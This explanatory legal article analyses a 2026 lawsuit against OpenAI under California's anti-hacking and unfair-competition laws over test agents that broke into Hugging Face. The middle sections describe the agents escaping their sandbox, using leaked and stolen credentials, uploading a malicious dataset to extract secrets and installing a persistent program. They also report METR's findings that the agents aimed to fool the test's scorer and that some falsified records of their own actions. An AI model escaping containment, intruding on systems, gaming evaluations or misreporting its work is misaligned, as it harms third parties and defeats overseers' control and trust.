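# Applying California's anti-hacking law to autonomous AI agents: LASST's September 2026 suit against OpenAI

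## The lawsuit and the three California laws it combines

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. The suit concerns a break-in that July, during an internal OpenAI test of how well its AI models could hack. AI agents in the test escaped the environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible. LASST argues that the intrusion broke California's anti-hacking law and that OpenAI is liable for its agents' actions.

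The case appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm from its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). It is hard because liability under anti-hacking laws depends on what a person knew and did, and no person typed the commands at Hugging Face.

### What an AI agent is

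An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools and takes many actions towards a goal without a person choosing each one. A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program finds commands in that text (run this script, fetch this page, log in with this password), carries them out and feeds the results back to the model, which then writes the next command. The loop can repeat many times before anyone looks at it. A developer can also run many copies at once. LASST alleges that roughly 700 agents took part in the breach, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

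Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a separate lawsuit, quotes OpenAI's guide for businesses, which describes agents as able to "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". The phrase contains both sides of the present dispute, because a company can say that it did no hacking if the agents acted independently, and a plaintiff can say that it did if they acted on the company's behalf.

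The word "agent" also has an older legal meaning, a person who acts for someone else, such as an employee who signs contracts for a firm. The firm is often liable for what the employee does on the job. LASST's statement that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" can be read in either sense. But American law has traditionally reserved the role of legal agent for persons, and software is not a person. Calling the software an "agent" therefore does not establish that OpenAI is liable, and LASST needs another way to connect the company to the intrusion.

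### Allegations, admissions and findings

A complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit. It sets out the facts the plaintiff thinks it can prove, the laws it believes the defendant broke, and the orders it wants from the court. The court has made no findings at this stage. It may later decide that the alleged conduct broke no law even if it happened, or, after hearing the evidence, that the facts were different.

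For the basic events, though, LASST relies heavily on OpenAI's own words. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which describes the complaint in the most detail, says much of LASST's account comes from two reports dated 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and an independent report by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had already acknowledged in July that more than one of its models attacked Hugging Face. Bloomberg put the number at three.

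Lawyers with no part in the case have read OpenAI's account in much the same way. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the London firm Mishcon de Reya, lists actions reported in that account: unauthorised access, use of compromised credentials, exploitation of vulnerabilities and retrieval of information from Hugging Face's live systems. The firm was writing about British law, which differs from California's.

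OpenAI has admitted the intrusion, but some news coverage still treats the whole episode as an allegation. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI sued over AI agents’ alleged hack of Hugging Face*, writes that the systems "allegedly" slipped out of their test environment. That caution is no longer needed for the intrusion itself, but it is appropriate for LASST's legal descriptions of the event, since OpenAI has not admitted that it accessed anything "knowingly", that its agents' acts count as its own, or that LASST suffered any injury.

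### The parties

LASST says its purpose is to use legal advocacy to make science and technology safer, with a focus on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. AIWI, a service that points AI whistleblowers towards legal help, says on its page *LASST* that Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator with more than 15 years of experience, founded the group in 2024. LASST also runs a fund that pays whistleblowers' legal costs.

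Sources differ on where LASST has its office. Constantin calls it a New York nonprofit, and its fundraising page also lists New York. Whitmer gives a LASST address in Washington, DC, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint of 12 November 2026. The complaint is more formal and probably more recent, so Washington is the better guess for the current office. The legal argument doesn't seem to depend on the location.

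LASST has been in disputes with OpenAI before. It helped organise Not For Private Gain, a coalition that lobbied the attorneys general of California and Delaware over OpenAI's plan to restructure, and LASST says this work helped persuade the company to keep its nonprofit in control. It also helped the advocacy group Encode write a brief in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit over the same restructuring. LASST follows other AI cases for precedents it could use in its own suits. One is *Mobley v. Workday*, which LASST describes as a holding on when the deployer of an AI agent is liable for the agent's actions. In the Hugging Face suit, LASST puts that question directly to a California court.

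LASST, the plaintiff, represents itself alongside the law firm Gerstein Harrow, according to Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. OpenAI Group PBC is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose.

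Hugging Face, the company whose systems the agents entered, is not a party. Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was taking no action. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that there are "structural reasons" for this, but he does not explain them in his published remarks. Earlier in September, the outlet that carries Sunil's article reported that Nvidia would buy Hugging Face for $13 billion. It is unclear whether Whitmer was referring to that deal.

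### How the three laws fit together

Hugging Face's absence from the suit explains much of how the claim is structured. California's anti-hacking statute allows civil suits only by the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data, and LASST is neither. It therefore needs one law to let it sue, a second to argue that OpenAI's conduct was illegal, and a third to answer an obvious objection.

1. **The Unfair Competition Law (UCL)**, in section 17200 and following of the Business and Professions Code, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff who has lost money or property through such a practice can sue under the UCL and borrow the illegality from some other statute, even one that gives the plaintiff no right to sue directly.
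2. **The Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA)**, section 502 of the Penal Code, is the statute LASST borrows. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused access to them, that it took or used data from them, and that it introduced a "computer contaminant", which is roughly the statute's term for malicious code.
3. **Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code**, which the legislature enacted through a bill known as AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

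LASST argues that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which the CDAFA forbids, and that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the agents acted on their own, because section 1714.46 rules out that defence. It argues that a business practice that breaks the CDAFA is also unlawful under the UCL, and that LASST may sue over the practice because it lost staff time as a result. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, civil society and the public on the incident instead of working on other projects.

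LASST's lawyers write that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law", a phrase that appears in the summary of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. It may be straightforward that a person who did what the agents did would have broken the law, but a judgment for LASST against OpenAI requires several more steps, which can fail in different ways.

If a court decides that diverted staff time is not a loss of money or property, the case ends there, however bad the hacking was. If the court accepts the loss but finds no CDAFA violation, LASST can still rely on its claim that OpenAI's conduct was *unfair*, a separate ground under the UCL that does not require a violation of another statute. Lotz quotes the core of LASST's argument, which is that OpenAI insists on "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", meaning that the company takes risks in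 its testing and leaves others to bear the damage.

Section 1714.46, which has drawn much of the attention, probably matters less than the coverage implies. It removes a defence for OpenAI, but LASST must still prove its own claims, and the CDAFA claim requires proof of knowledge. LASST seems to have seen the problem, since it pleads knowledge in two ways. It alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true, and courts may treat it as knowledge. The first allegation depends on whether a court will consider software capable of knowledge at all. For the second, LASST needs evidence of what particular people at OpenAI had seen before July.

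LASST asks for attorneys' fees and court orders forbidding further unauthorised access and unfair practices. It does not seek damages. Whitmer told Lotz he hopes such an order would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop their models.

### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

OpenAI's public answer is a single sentence from a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, which several outlets carried. He said "Hugging Face was a serious incident and we've taken a series of actions" and called the lawsuit "completely without merit". He did not say which part of the claim is wrong. OpenAI could contest LASST's right to sue, the claim that OpenAI "caused" the access, or the allegation that it acted knowingly, and it may well contest all three.

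OpenAI's first formal response would normally be either an answer, which responds to the allegations and lists defences, or a demurrer, a motion in which it argues that the complaint states no valid claim. When ruling on a demurrer, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would add up to a violation. That ruling could matter more here than any later dispute over evidence, because OpenAI itself supplied many of the facts and the legal theory is new.

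As of early December 2026, there is no public report of either document, and no press account gives a case number, names a judge or mentions a ruling. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened. Defendants usually have 30 days from receiving the complaint to respond, but extensions are common, and the court's docket may well contain filings that no journalist has covered. No court is known to have decided whether OpenAI broke the CDAFA, or whether LASST may sue over it.

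Two later lawsuits are easy to mistake for this one. The Irreplaceable Education Fund suit, filed on 12 November, shares its court, its main statute and some of its lawyers, including Whitmer, and opens with the same July intrusion. But LASST is only counsel in that suit. The plaintiffs are four other organisations, including Public Citizen, and they are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the state's behalf, alleging that it misled the public about how unsafe its products are. The state now calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

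## What the complaint says the agents did to Hugging Face

LASST alleges that, starting on 10 July 2026, OpenAI's agents used leaked passwords and access keys to look for private datasets on Hugging Face. The agents also allegedly uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers disclose secrets, and gained administrative access to several internal clusters, which are groups of machines that work as one system. They did this during ExploitGym, a test that scores AI agents on finding and exploiting software flaws, after leaving their test environment on 8 July.

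LASST did not witness these events, and much of its account rests on two reports dated 26 August. OpenAI's report covers the intrusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents METR's findings from the agents' messages and transcripts. The earliest account is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, when the company did not yet know whose agents had broken in. Hugging Face published a longer timeline on 27 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary.

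### The leaked credentials

LASST alleges that on 10 and 11 July agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials to request access to private datasets. OpenAI admits most of this. It says an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July, confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face's platform, and passed the credentials to other agents. Over the next three days, agents used such credentials to extend their access.

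The account of the requests for private datasets seems to come from METR. Wijk and colleagues write that agents spent the rest of 10 July trying to open accounts and asking for access to private data. OpenAI doesn't mention the requests in its narrative for that day. In its table of events, it lists similar requests on 26 May, made during separate research that it has no evidence was linked to the July intrusion. OpenAI told METR that it had not seen any of the attempts to open accounts succeed.

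The first 14 credentials were already on the public internet, so the agents did not steal them, although some coverage calls the credentials stolen. OpenAI admits that its agents both read and used them. It could point out that anyone might have read them, but using a password is a different act from reading it on a public page. From 11 July the agents also took credentials that had never been public, and those can fairly be called stolen.

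### The malicious dataset

Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. OpenAI admits that on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that caused those servers to return confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's production (live) systems. According to OpenAI's table of events, the upload occurred at 04:35 UTC and the first disclosure came three minutes later. By 05:04 the credentials were on the agents' shared message board. METR traces both this method and the discovery of the leaked user credentials to a single agent, called 38148c.

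LASST's allegation closely follows OpenAI's wording, so OpenAI is unlikely to dispute the facts. Hugging Face had also reported a malicious dataset on 16 July, before either company connected the intrusion to OpenAI.

The two companies' accounts differ on one detail. Hugging Face's first disclosure describes a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its servers, whereas OpenAI writes that the first upload only made the server return information, and that agents did not run their own commands there until about 16:00 UTC. Hugging Face's later timeline resolves this by describing two methods, one that returned files and another that ran code. The difference may matter legally because the CDAFA treats taking data and introducing harmful code separately. OpenAI admits that its agents also introduced code, by installing a program on Hugging Face's servers that let them keep sending commands.

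### Access to the internal clusters

For the third act, LASST quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrative access across multiple clusters in "under 13 hours". Willison reports the same figure in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, citing a talk OpenAI gave in early August.

The 13 hours run from the first command on a Hugging Face server, on the afternoon of 11 July, to the early hours of 12 July. The servers were already leaking secrets on the morning of 11 July, so the same progress took about a day if counted from the first leak.

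OpenAI admits that its agents ran code on 41 production servers and obtained root access, or full control, on at least one production machine. It is less clear that they controlled several clusters. The detailed part of OpenAI's report says the agents had administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and created a workload with special privileges in another. One passage describes the administrator-level access as "read-only". OpenAI could therefore argue that "administrative control over several clusters" overstates what happened. But its own summary uses similar wording, and Hugging Face also reported that the intruder moved into "several internal clusters".

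The agents continued through 12 and 13 July, collecting credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging service, and downloading four private code repositories. They also modified a private repository and proposed a change to the company's source code, but the change was never released. Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access. OpenAI's security alert came six days later and concerned activity on its own systems.

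### How many agents, how many actions, how long

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on the message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. LASST repeats both figures, according to Constantin. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most took no part. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's November suit, refers only to "hundreds" of agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts METR's figure with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible.

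The figure of 700 agents is an estimate. METR used AI models to sort the agents' activity, and it notes that some agents may have joined only briefly. The legal claim probably doesn't depend on the exact number, since unauthorised entry by even one agent would raise the same questions about OpenAI's responsibility.

Accounts also differ on how many AI *models* were behind these agents. OpenAI names two: an unreleased research model, which did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that was running with reduced safeguards. Bloomberg counts three, which may include another internal model, whose agents broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended.

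The count of actions comes from Hugging Face, which reported "more than 17,000 recorded events" on 16 July and about 17,600 actions in its later timeline. This is easy to misread as the number of actions inside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals:

| Date | Actions Hugging Face recovered |
|---|---:|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
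| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The agents did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July. More than a quarter of the recovered actions (4,914 of 17,613) came before then, so at most about 12,700 of them can have taken place inside those systems. The list probably misses some actions, because Hugging Face reconstructed it from logs on an outside server that the agents had used as a base.

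The published figures for the length of the attack vary from two and a half days to six, mainly because they start at different points:

- **About two and a half days** is the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, from 11 to 13 July. The attorney general uses this figure.
- **About four and a half days** covers the whole campaign that Hugging Face reconstructed, starting early on 9 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to separate this period from the time inside its systems.
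- **Six days** is the Washington Examiner's figure. It seems to count from 8 July, when the agents set up the message board that METR studied.

Two and a half days is the most useful figure for a claim about unauthorised access to Hugging Face, though any use of the leaked credentials on 10 July would fall just outside that period.

### What the agents were after

LASST alleges that the agents broke in to get data that would help them score better on the test. OpenAI and Hugging Face broadly agree that this was the aim. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a byproduct of their attempts to solve the test, and Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions.

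METR's more specific explanation is that some of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible. Each task asks an agent to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into a target program. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

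The agents had already found a shortcut for producing the correct flags. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flags and reject any that came from a shortcut. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, and that looking for answers was a secondary aim.

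METR's version is probably better, because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from traces on its systems. LASST doesn't need to choose between the two, since either a stolen answer or information about the scorer could have helped an agent score better.

The intrusion did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the shortcut alone would have been enough.

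The agents' motive may affect how blameworthy the episode looks. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His statement helps OpenAI answer any suggestion of sabotage, but it helps much less on whether the agents had permission, because in every account they were looking for information that Hugging Face had not given them.

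### What they reached

Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related hacking test. The only customer records the agents read were operational metadata about search queries on the company's dataset service. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets, applications or software packages.

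These limits concern customers, but the agents took considerably more from Hugging Face itself. OpenAI admits that they accessed the four code repositories, the credentials and "limited internal data", which it does not define precisely.

OpenAI's report adds detail about the test data. Agents downloaded a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. They copied a smaller private archive, encrypted it and uploaded it in pieces to a public dataset on Hugging Face. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and another read ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating AI models. It is unclear whether that evaluation dataset is one of Hugging Face's five. These details matter for the claim because they describe agents copying and moving private data, not just viewing it.

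The most obvious costs of the intrusion fell on Hugging Face, which is not suing. It had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists.

### Which facts OpenAI could still dispute

OpenAI would find it very hard to deny that its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, which had also found the address of an OpenAI server. California's evidence rules generally allow a plaintiff to use a defendant's own statements against it, so LASST should be able to rely on OpenAI's report as evidence of the central events.

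The facts that come only from METR are easier to challenge. METR is not a party to the case, and LASST might need its investigators to testify before a court would accept their findings as evidence. The investigators report that they spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". In around 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, although the cases METR found were small tests. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

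These weaknesses mostly affect the figure of 700 and the claims about the agents' motive. They do little to weaken LASST's account of the malicious upload or the access to the clusters, which OpenAI describes in its own report. But METR doesn't independently confirm the details of those events, because the extent of the security breach was outside its remit and its investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. LASST therefore relies on OpenAI's account for the 41 servers and the 13 hours.

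It may be difficult to learn the facts behind that word. The attorney general pleads the state's facts "on information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for things they believe but cannot yet prove first-hand, and alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI also writes that outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were assisting its lawyers. It might claim legal privilege over some of their work and refuse to hand it over.

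## The acts the anti-hacking law forbids

The CDAFA is a criminal statute, and section 502(c) lists 14 offences. For its "unlawful" claim under the UCL, LASST has to show that OpenAI's conduct amounted to at least one of them. It does not need a prosecution or a conviction.

In the California Penal Code's *Section 502* (2024), the legislature gives its purpose as to "expand the degree of protection" that people, businesses and government agencies have against tampering and unauthorised access. The last amendment, the California Legislature's *AB 814* (2019), only made clear that computers in motor vehicles are covered too. Five of the offences matter here:

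- (c)(2): knowingly accessing a computer and, without permission, taking, copying or using data from it.
- (c)(3): knowingly and without permission using computer services, such as processing time or storage, or causing their use.
- (c)(4): knowingly accessing a computer and, without permission, adding, altering, damaging or deleting data or software.
- (c)(7): knowingly and without permission accessing a computer, or causing access to it.
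- (c)(8): knowingly introducing a "computer contaminant" into a computer.

LASST appears to plead three of these acts: (c)(2), (c)(7) and (c)(8). Bot Mutiny gives no clause numbers, but the allegations it describes closely match the wording of those clauses. There is no sign that LASST pleads (c)(3) or (c)(4), although both seem to fit, because the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, which uses processing time, and modified a private code repository. LASST may have decided that three were enough, since a single violation is sufficient.

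Clause (c)(7) is probably the most useful of the three to LASST. It covers anyone who *causes* access, wording that (c)(2) and (c)(8) lack, and it doesn't require that anyone took or damaged anything. A first violation that causes no alteration, damage or loss of service is only an infraction, with a fine of at most $1,000, whereas violations of (c)(2) and (c)(4) can be felonies. But an infraction is as unlawful as a felony under the UCL, so the lighter penalty doesn't weaken LASST's claim.

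### How the agents' acts match the clauses

For every act in the table below, LASST must show that the act counts as OpenAI's and that OpenAI acted knowingly, along with other elements that vary by act. The first three acts come from press descriptions of LASST's complaint, and the last three come from accounts by OpenAI and Hugging Face.

| Act | Clause it may break | What the clause requires | Easier to prove | Harder to prove |
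|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting private datasets with leaked credentials | (c)(7) | Access; no permission | The requests communicated with Hugging Face's systems, and the account holders had not agreed to them | That the July requests took place, since the account of them seems to come from METR |
| Uploading a dataset that made servers disclose secrets | (c)(2) and (c)(8) | For (c)(2), access and taking or using data without permission; for (c)(8), introducing a contaminant | OpenAI admits the upload and the disclosure | That the dataset was a set of "computer instructions" |
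| Gaining administrative access to internal clusters | (c)(7), perhaps (c)(3) | Access to computers, or use of their services; no permission | OpenAI admits that agents ran code on 41 production servers | How many clusters the agents controlled, though any unauthorised access is enough |
| Installing a program to keep sending commands | (c)(8), perhaps (c)(4) | Introducing a contaminant, or adding software without permission | A program is plainly a set of instructions | What the program was designed to do with information on the servers |
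| Downloading four private code repositories | (c)(2) | Access; taking or copying data without permission | OpenAI admits it | Very little |
| Modifying a private repository | (c)(4) | Access; adding or altering data without permission | The change left a record | Very little, but LASST does not seem to plead this clause |

The downloads are the simplest violation on the list because the agents copied private repositories. Identifying this violation did not require anyone to interpret a file format or decide how much control an administrator account gives.

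### What counts as access

The statute defines "access" very broadly. It includes entering a computer, giving it instructions, making it process data or produce output, and communicating with its "logical, arithmetical, or memory function resources". Read literally, this covers opening any web page, because the visitor's browser communicates with the site's server. Whether the visit is an offence then depends almost entirely on permission.

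A California appeals court took a narrower view in *Chrisman v. City of Los Angeles* (2007). Kelly Chrisman, a Los Angeles police officer, had used department computers to look up celebrities and other people without a police reason. The court held that this was misconduct but did not violate section 502. It read the definition as describing something like hacking, and Chrisman had only asked the system for information it was built to give officers.

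The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, came close to the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Christensen* (2015). Anthony Pellicano, a private investigator, had paid another Los Angeles officer, who had a valid password, to search police databases. The court held that logging in with a valid password is still "access", and that (c)(2) does not require the access itself to be unauthorised. A person violates that clause by knowingly accessing a database and then taking or using the information without permission.

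These decisions are hard to reconcile. A San Francisco trial judge would have to give *Chrisman* more weight, because published decisions of California's appeals courts bind the state's trial courts, while a federal court's reading of a California statute is only persuasive. The conflict probably doesn't matter for Hugging Face, though, because the agents accessed its systems under either decision. They communicated with the systems, which is enough under *Christensen*, and they broke in and ran commands on production servers that Hugging Face had never opened to outsiders, which is enough under *Chrisman*.

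### When access is "without permission"

The statute does not define "without permission", and most disputes over the phrase have involved people who already had some permission. The officers in *Chrisman* and *Christensen* had passwords from their employer. Two other Ninth Circuit cases involved companies that accessed a website on behalf of its users.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned a company, Power, whose site combined people's social network accounts. Facebook users agreed to let Power into their accounts, and Power used that access to promote itself. Facebook sent a letter telling Power to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses and carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that Power had implied permission at first, through the users' consent, but lost it on receiving the letter and from then on violated both the CDAFA and the federal anti-hacking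 law. Under this decision, an account holder's consent may not be enough once the owner of the computers has objected.

In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), by contrast, the Ninth Circuit found no violation of the CDAFA. Rimini provided support to businesses that used Oracle's software, and it downloaded support files from Oracle's website for customers who were entitled to them. It used automated tools, which the site's terms of use prohibited. The court reasoned that Rimini was generally allowed to take the files, and that using a forbidden method did not turn permitted copying into a computer crime.

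An outsider's break-in avoids most of these difficulties, because a court doesn't have to decide whether an employee misused a valid login, when a user's consent ran out, or whether breaking a website's terms is a crime. No one with the authority to do so had given OpenAI's agents permission to enter Hugging Face's production servers or copy its private code.

A working password shows only that the system cannot distinguish whoever enters it from the account's owner. OpenAI could still argue that the leaked credentials gave some permission, because they were already public and they worked. But Shouse Law, a criminal defence firm, gives an example of unauthorised access in which a woman guesses her husband's work email password and reads his messages. Finding a public password takes less effort than guessing one, but the account's owner has not agreed to the access in either case.

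OpenAI's best precedent on this point may be *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held there that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization" under the federal law. That holding would cover reading the credentials but not using them to get past a login. The firm also suggests that the federal law most strongly protects data behind technical barriers such as authentication.

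OpenAI has a somewhat better argument about the malicious dataset. Uploading datasets is a normal use of Hugging Face, so OpenAI could compare this upload to Rimini's downloads, which were a permitted activity carried out in a prohibited way. The comparison fails because Oracle's customers were entitled to the files that Rimini took for them. No Hugging Face user is entitled to the company's production credentials, so taking them was not allowed even if uploading the dataset was.

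### Whether the malicious dataset was a "computer contaminant"

Section 502(b) defines a contaminant as any set of computer instructions "designed to modify, damage, destroy, record, or transmit information" in a computer without the permission of the information's owner. It mentions viruses, worms, and other instructions that "usurp the normal operation" of a computer only as examples.

The statute's definition of "data" includes computer programs and instructions, which weakens OpenAI's natural objection that a dataset is data, not instructions. A better test is what the upload did. Rows of ordinary text would not cause a server to return its own credentials, so the upload must have contained something that directed the server to find and return them, which can fairly be called an instruction. The upload also seems to have been designed to transmit information without the owner's permission,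 because its only use to the agents was to return confidential information.

OpenAI still has a respectable argument. Courts often interpret a general term in light of the examples that follow it, and viruses and worms are programs that spread or take over a machine. A file that exploits a server's normal processing to read a few secrets does not closely resemble those programs. And because the CDAFA is a criminal law, a judge may resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour under the rule of lenity.

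If LASST's contaminant claim rests only on the first upload, the dataset that returned files, it rests on the most debatable example. The later method that ran code on Hugging Face's servers and the program that agents installed there are stronger candidates. Both involve instructions in the everyday sense, and a program that gives an intruder lasting control is much closer to the statute's concept of usurping a computer's operation.

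The word "designed" could also be disputed. An agent made the upload, and OpenAI might argue that only a person can design something for a purpose. A judge could avoid the problem by reading "designed to" as a description of what the instructions are built to do, whoever wrote them. Otherwise, the question becomes part of the wider dispute over whose knowledge counts.

### Amazon v. Perplexity: an agent with a user behind it

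The Ninth Circuit has also applied the CDAFA to an AI agent, and so far the AI company is winning. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI startup, in federal court in San Francisco on 4 November 2025. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its software was shopping on a real person's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon's CDAFA claim uses (c)(7), the clause that seems to fit LASST's main allegation.

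Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. A user might ask it to find a product on Amazon. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser carries out the steps, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon had tried to block the Assistant and had sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop.

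Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, on 9 March 2026. She thought the question was close but that Amazon would probably win. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not Amazon's customers had. Similarly, in *Power Ventures*, users' consent stopped being enough once the site's owner objected. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

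The order never took effect. Judge Chesney delayed it for seven days so that Perplexity could go to the Ninth Circuit. That court then put the order on hold for the length of the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

On 4 August a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The panel held that it is the user, not Perplexity, who accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. It also held that the Assistant itself could not be the one accessing them, because the federal law applies to persons. The judges wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also relied on the rule of lenity, and worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal liability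 for using an AI browser.

The panel spent much less time on the CDAFA. It accepted that California's definition of "access" is broader than the federal one, but held that it still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. Since that person was the user, the California claim failed along with the federal one. This reasoning seems thin, because Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for acting on Amazon's site, and the California definition expressly includes causing input to a computer. A state judge, who is free to disagree with the Ninth Circuit about California law, might want a fuller explanation of why sending those instructions did not count as access by Perplexity.

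Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, supported the request. In its brief, the association said the decision created "profound uncertainty" about when an AI agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

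The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported the next day. That is the latest reported ruling, and the case now returns to Judge Chesney. The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, so Amazon could still win with better evidence about how much control Perplexity has over the Assistant.

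### Why the Perplexity ruling may not protect OpenAI

OpenAI will probably cite the decision anyway, because it is recent, involves the same clause, and contains a clear statement that an AI agent is a tool. But the panel's reasoning depends on the agent having a user. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in the appeal, welcomed the result on the ground that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. In the July intrusion, no Hugging Face customer had asked an agent to do anything. OpenAI had launched the agents for its own test, and the 14 people whose credentials leaked had not sent them.

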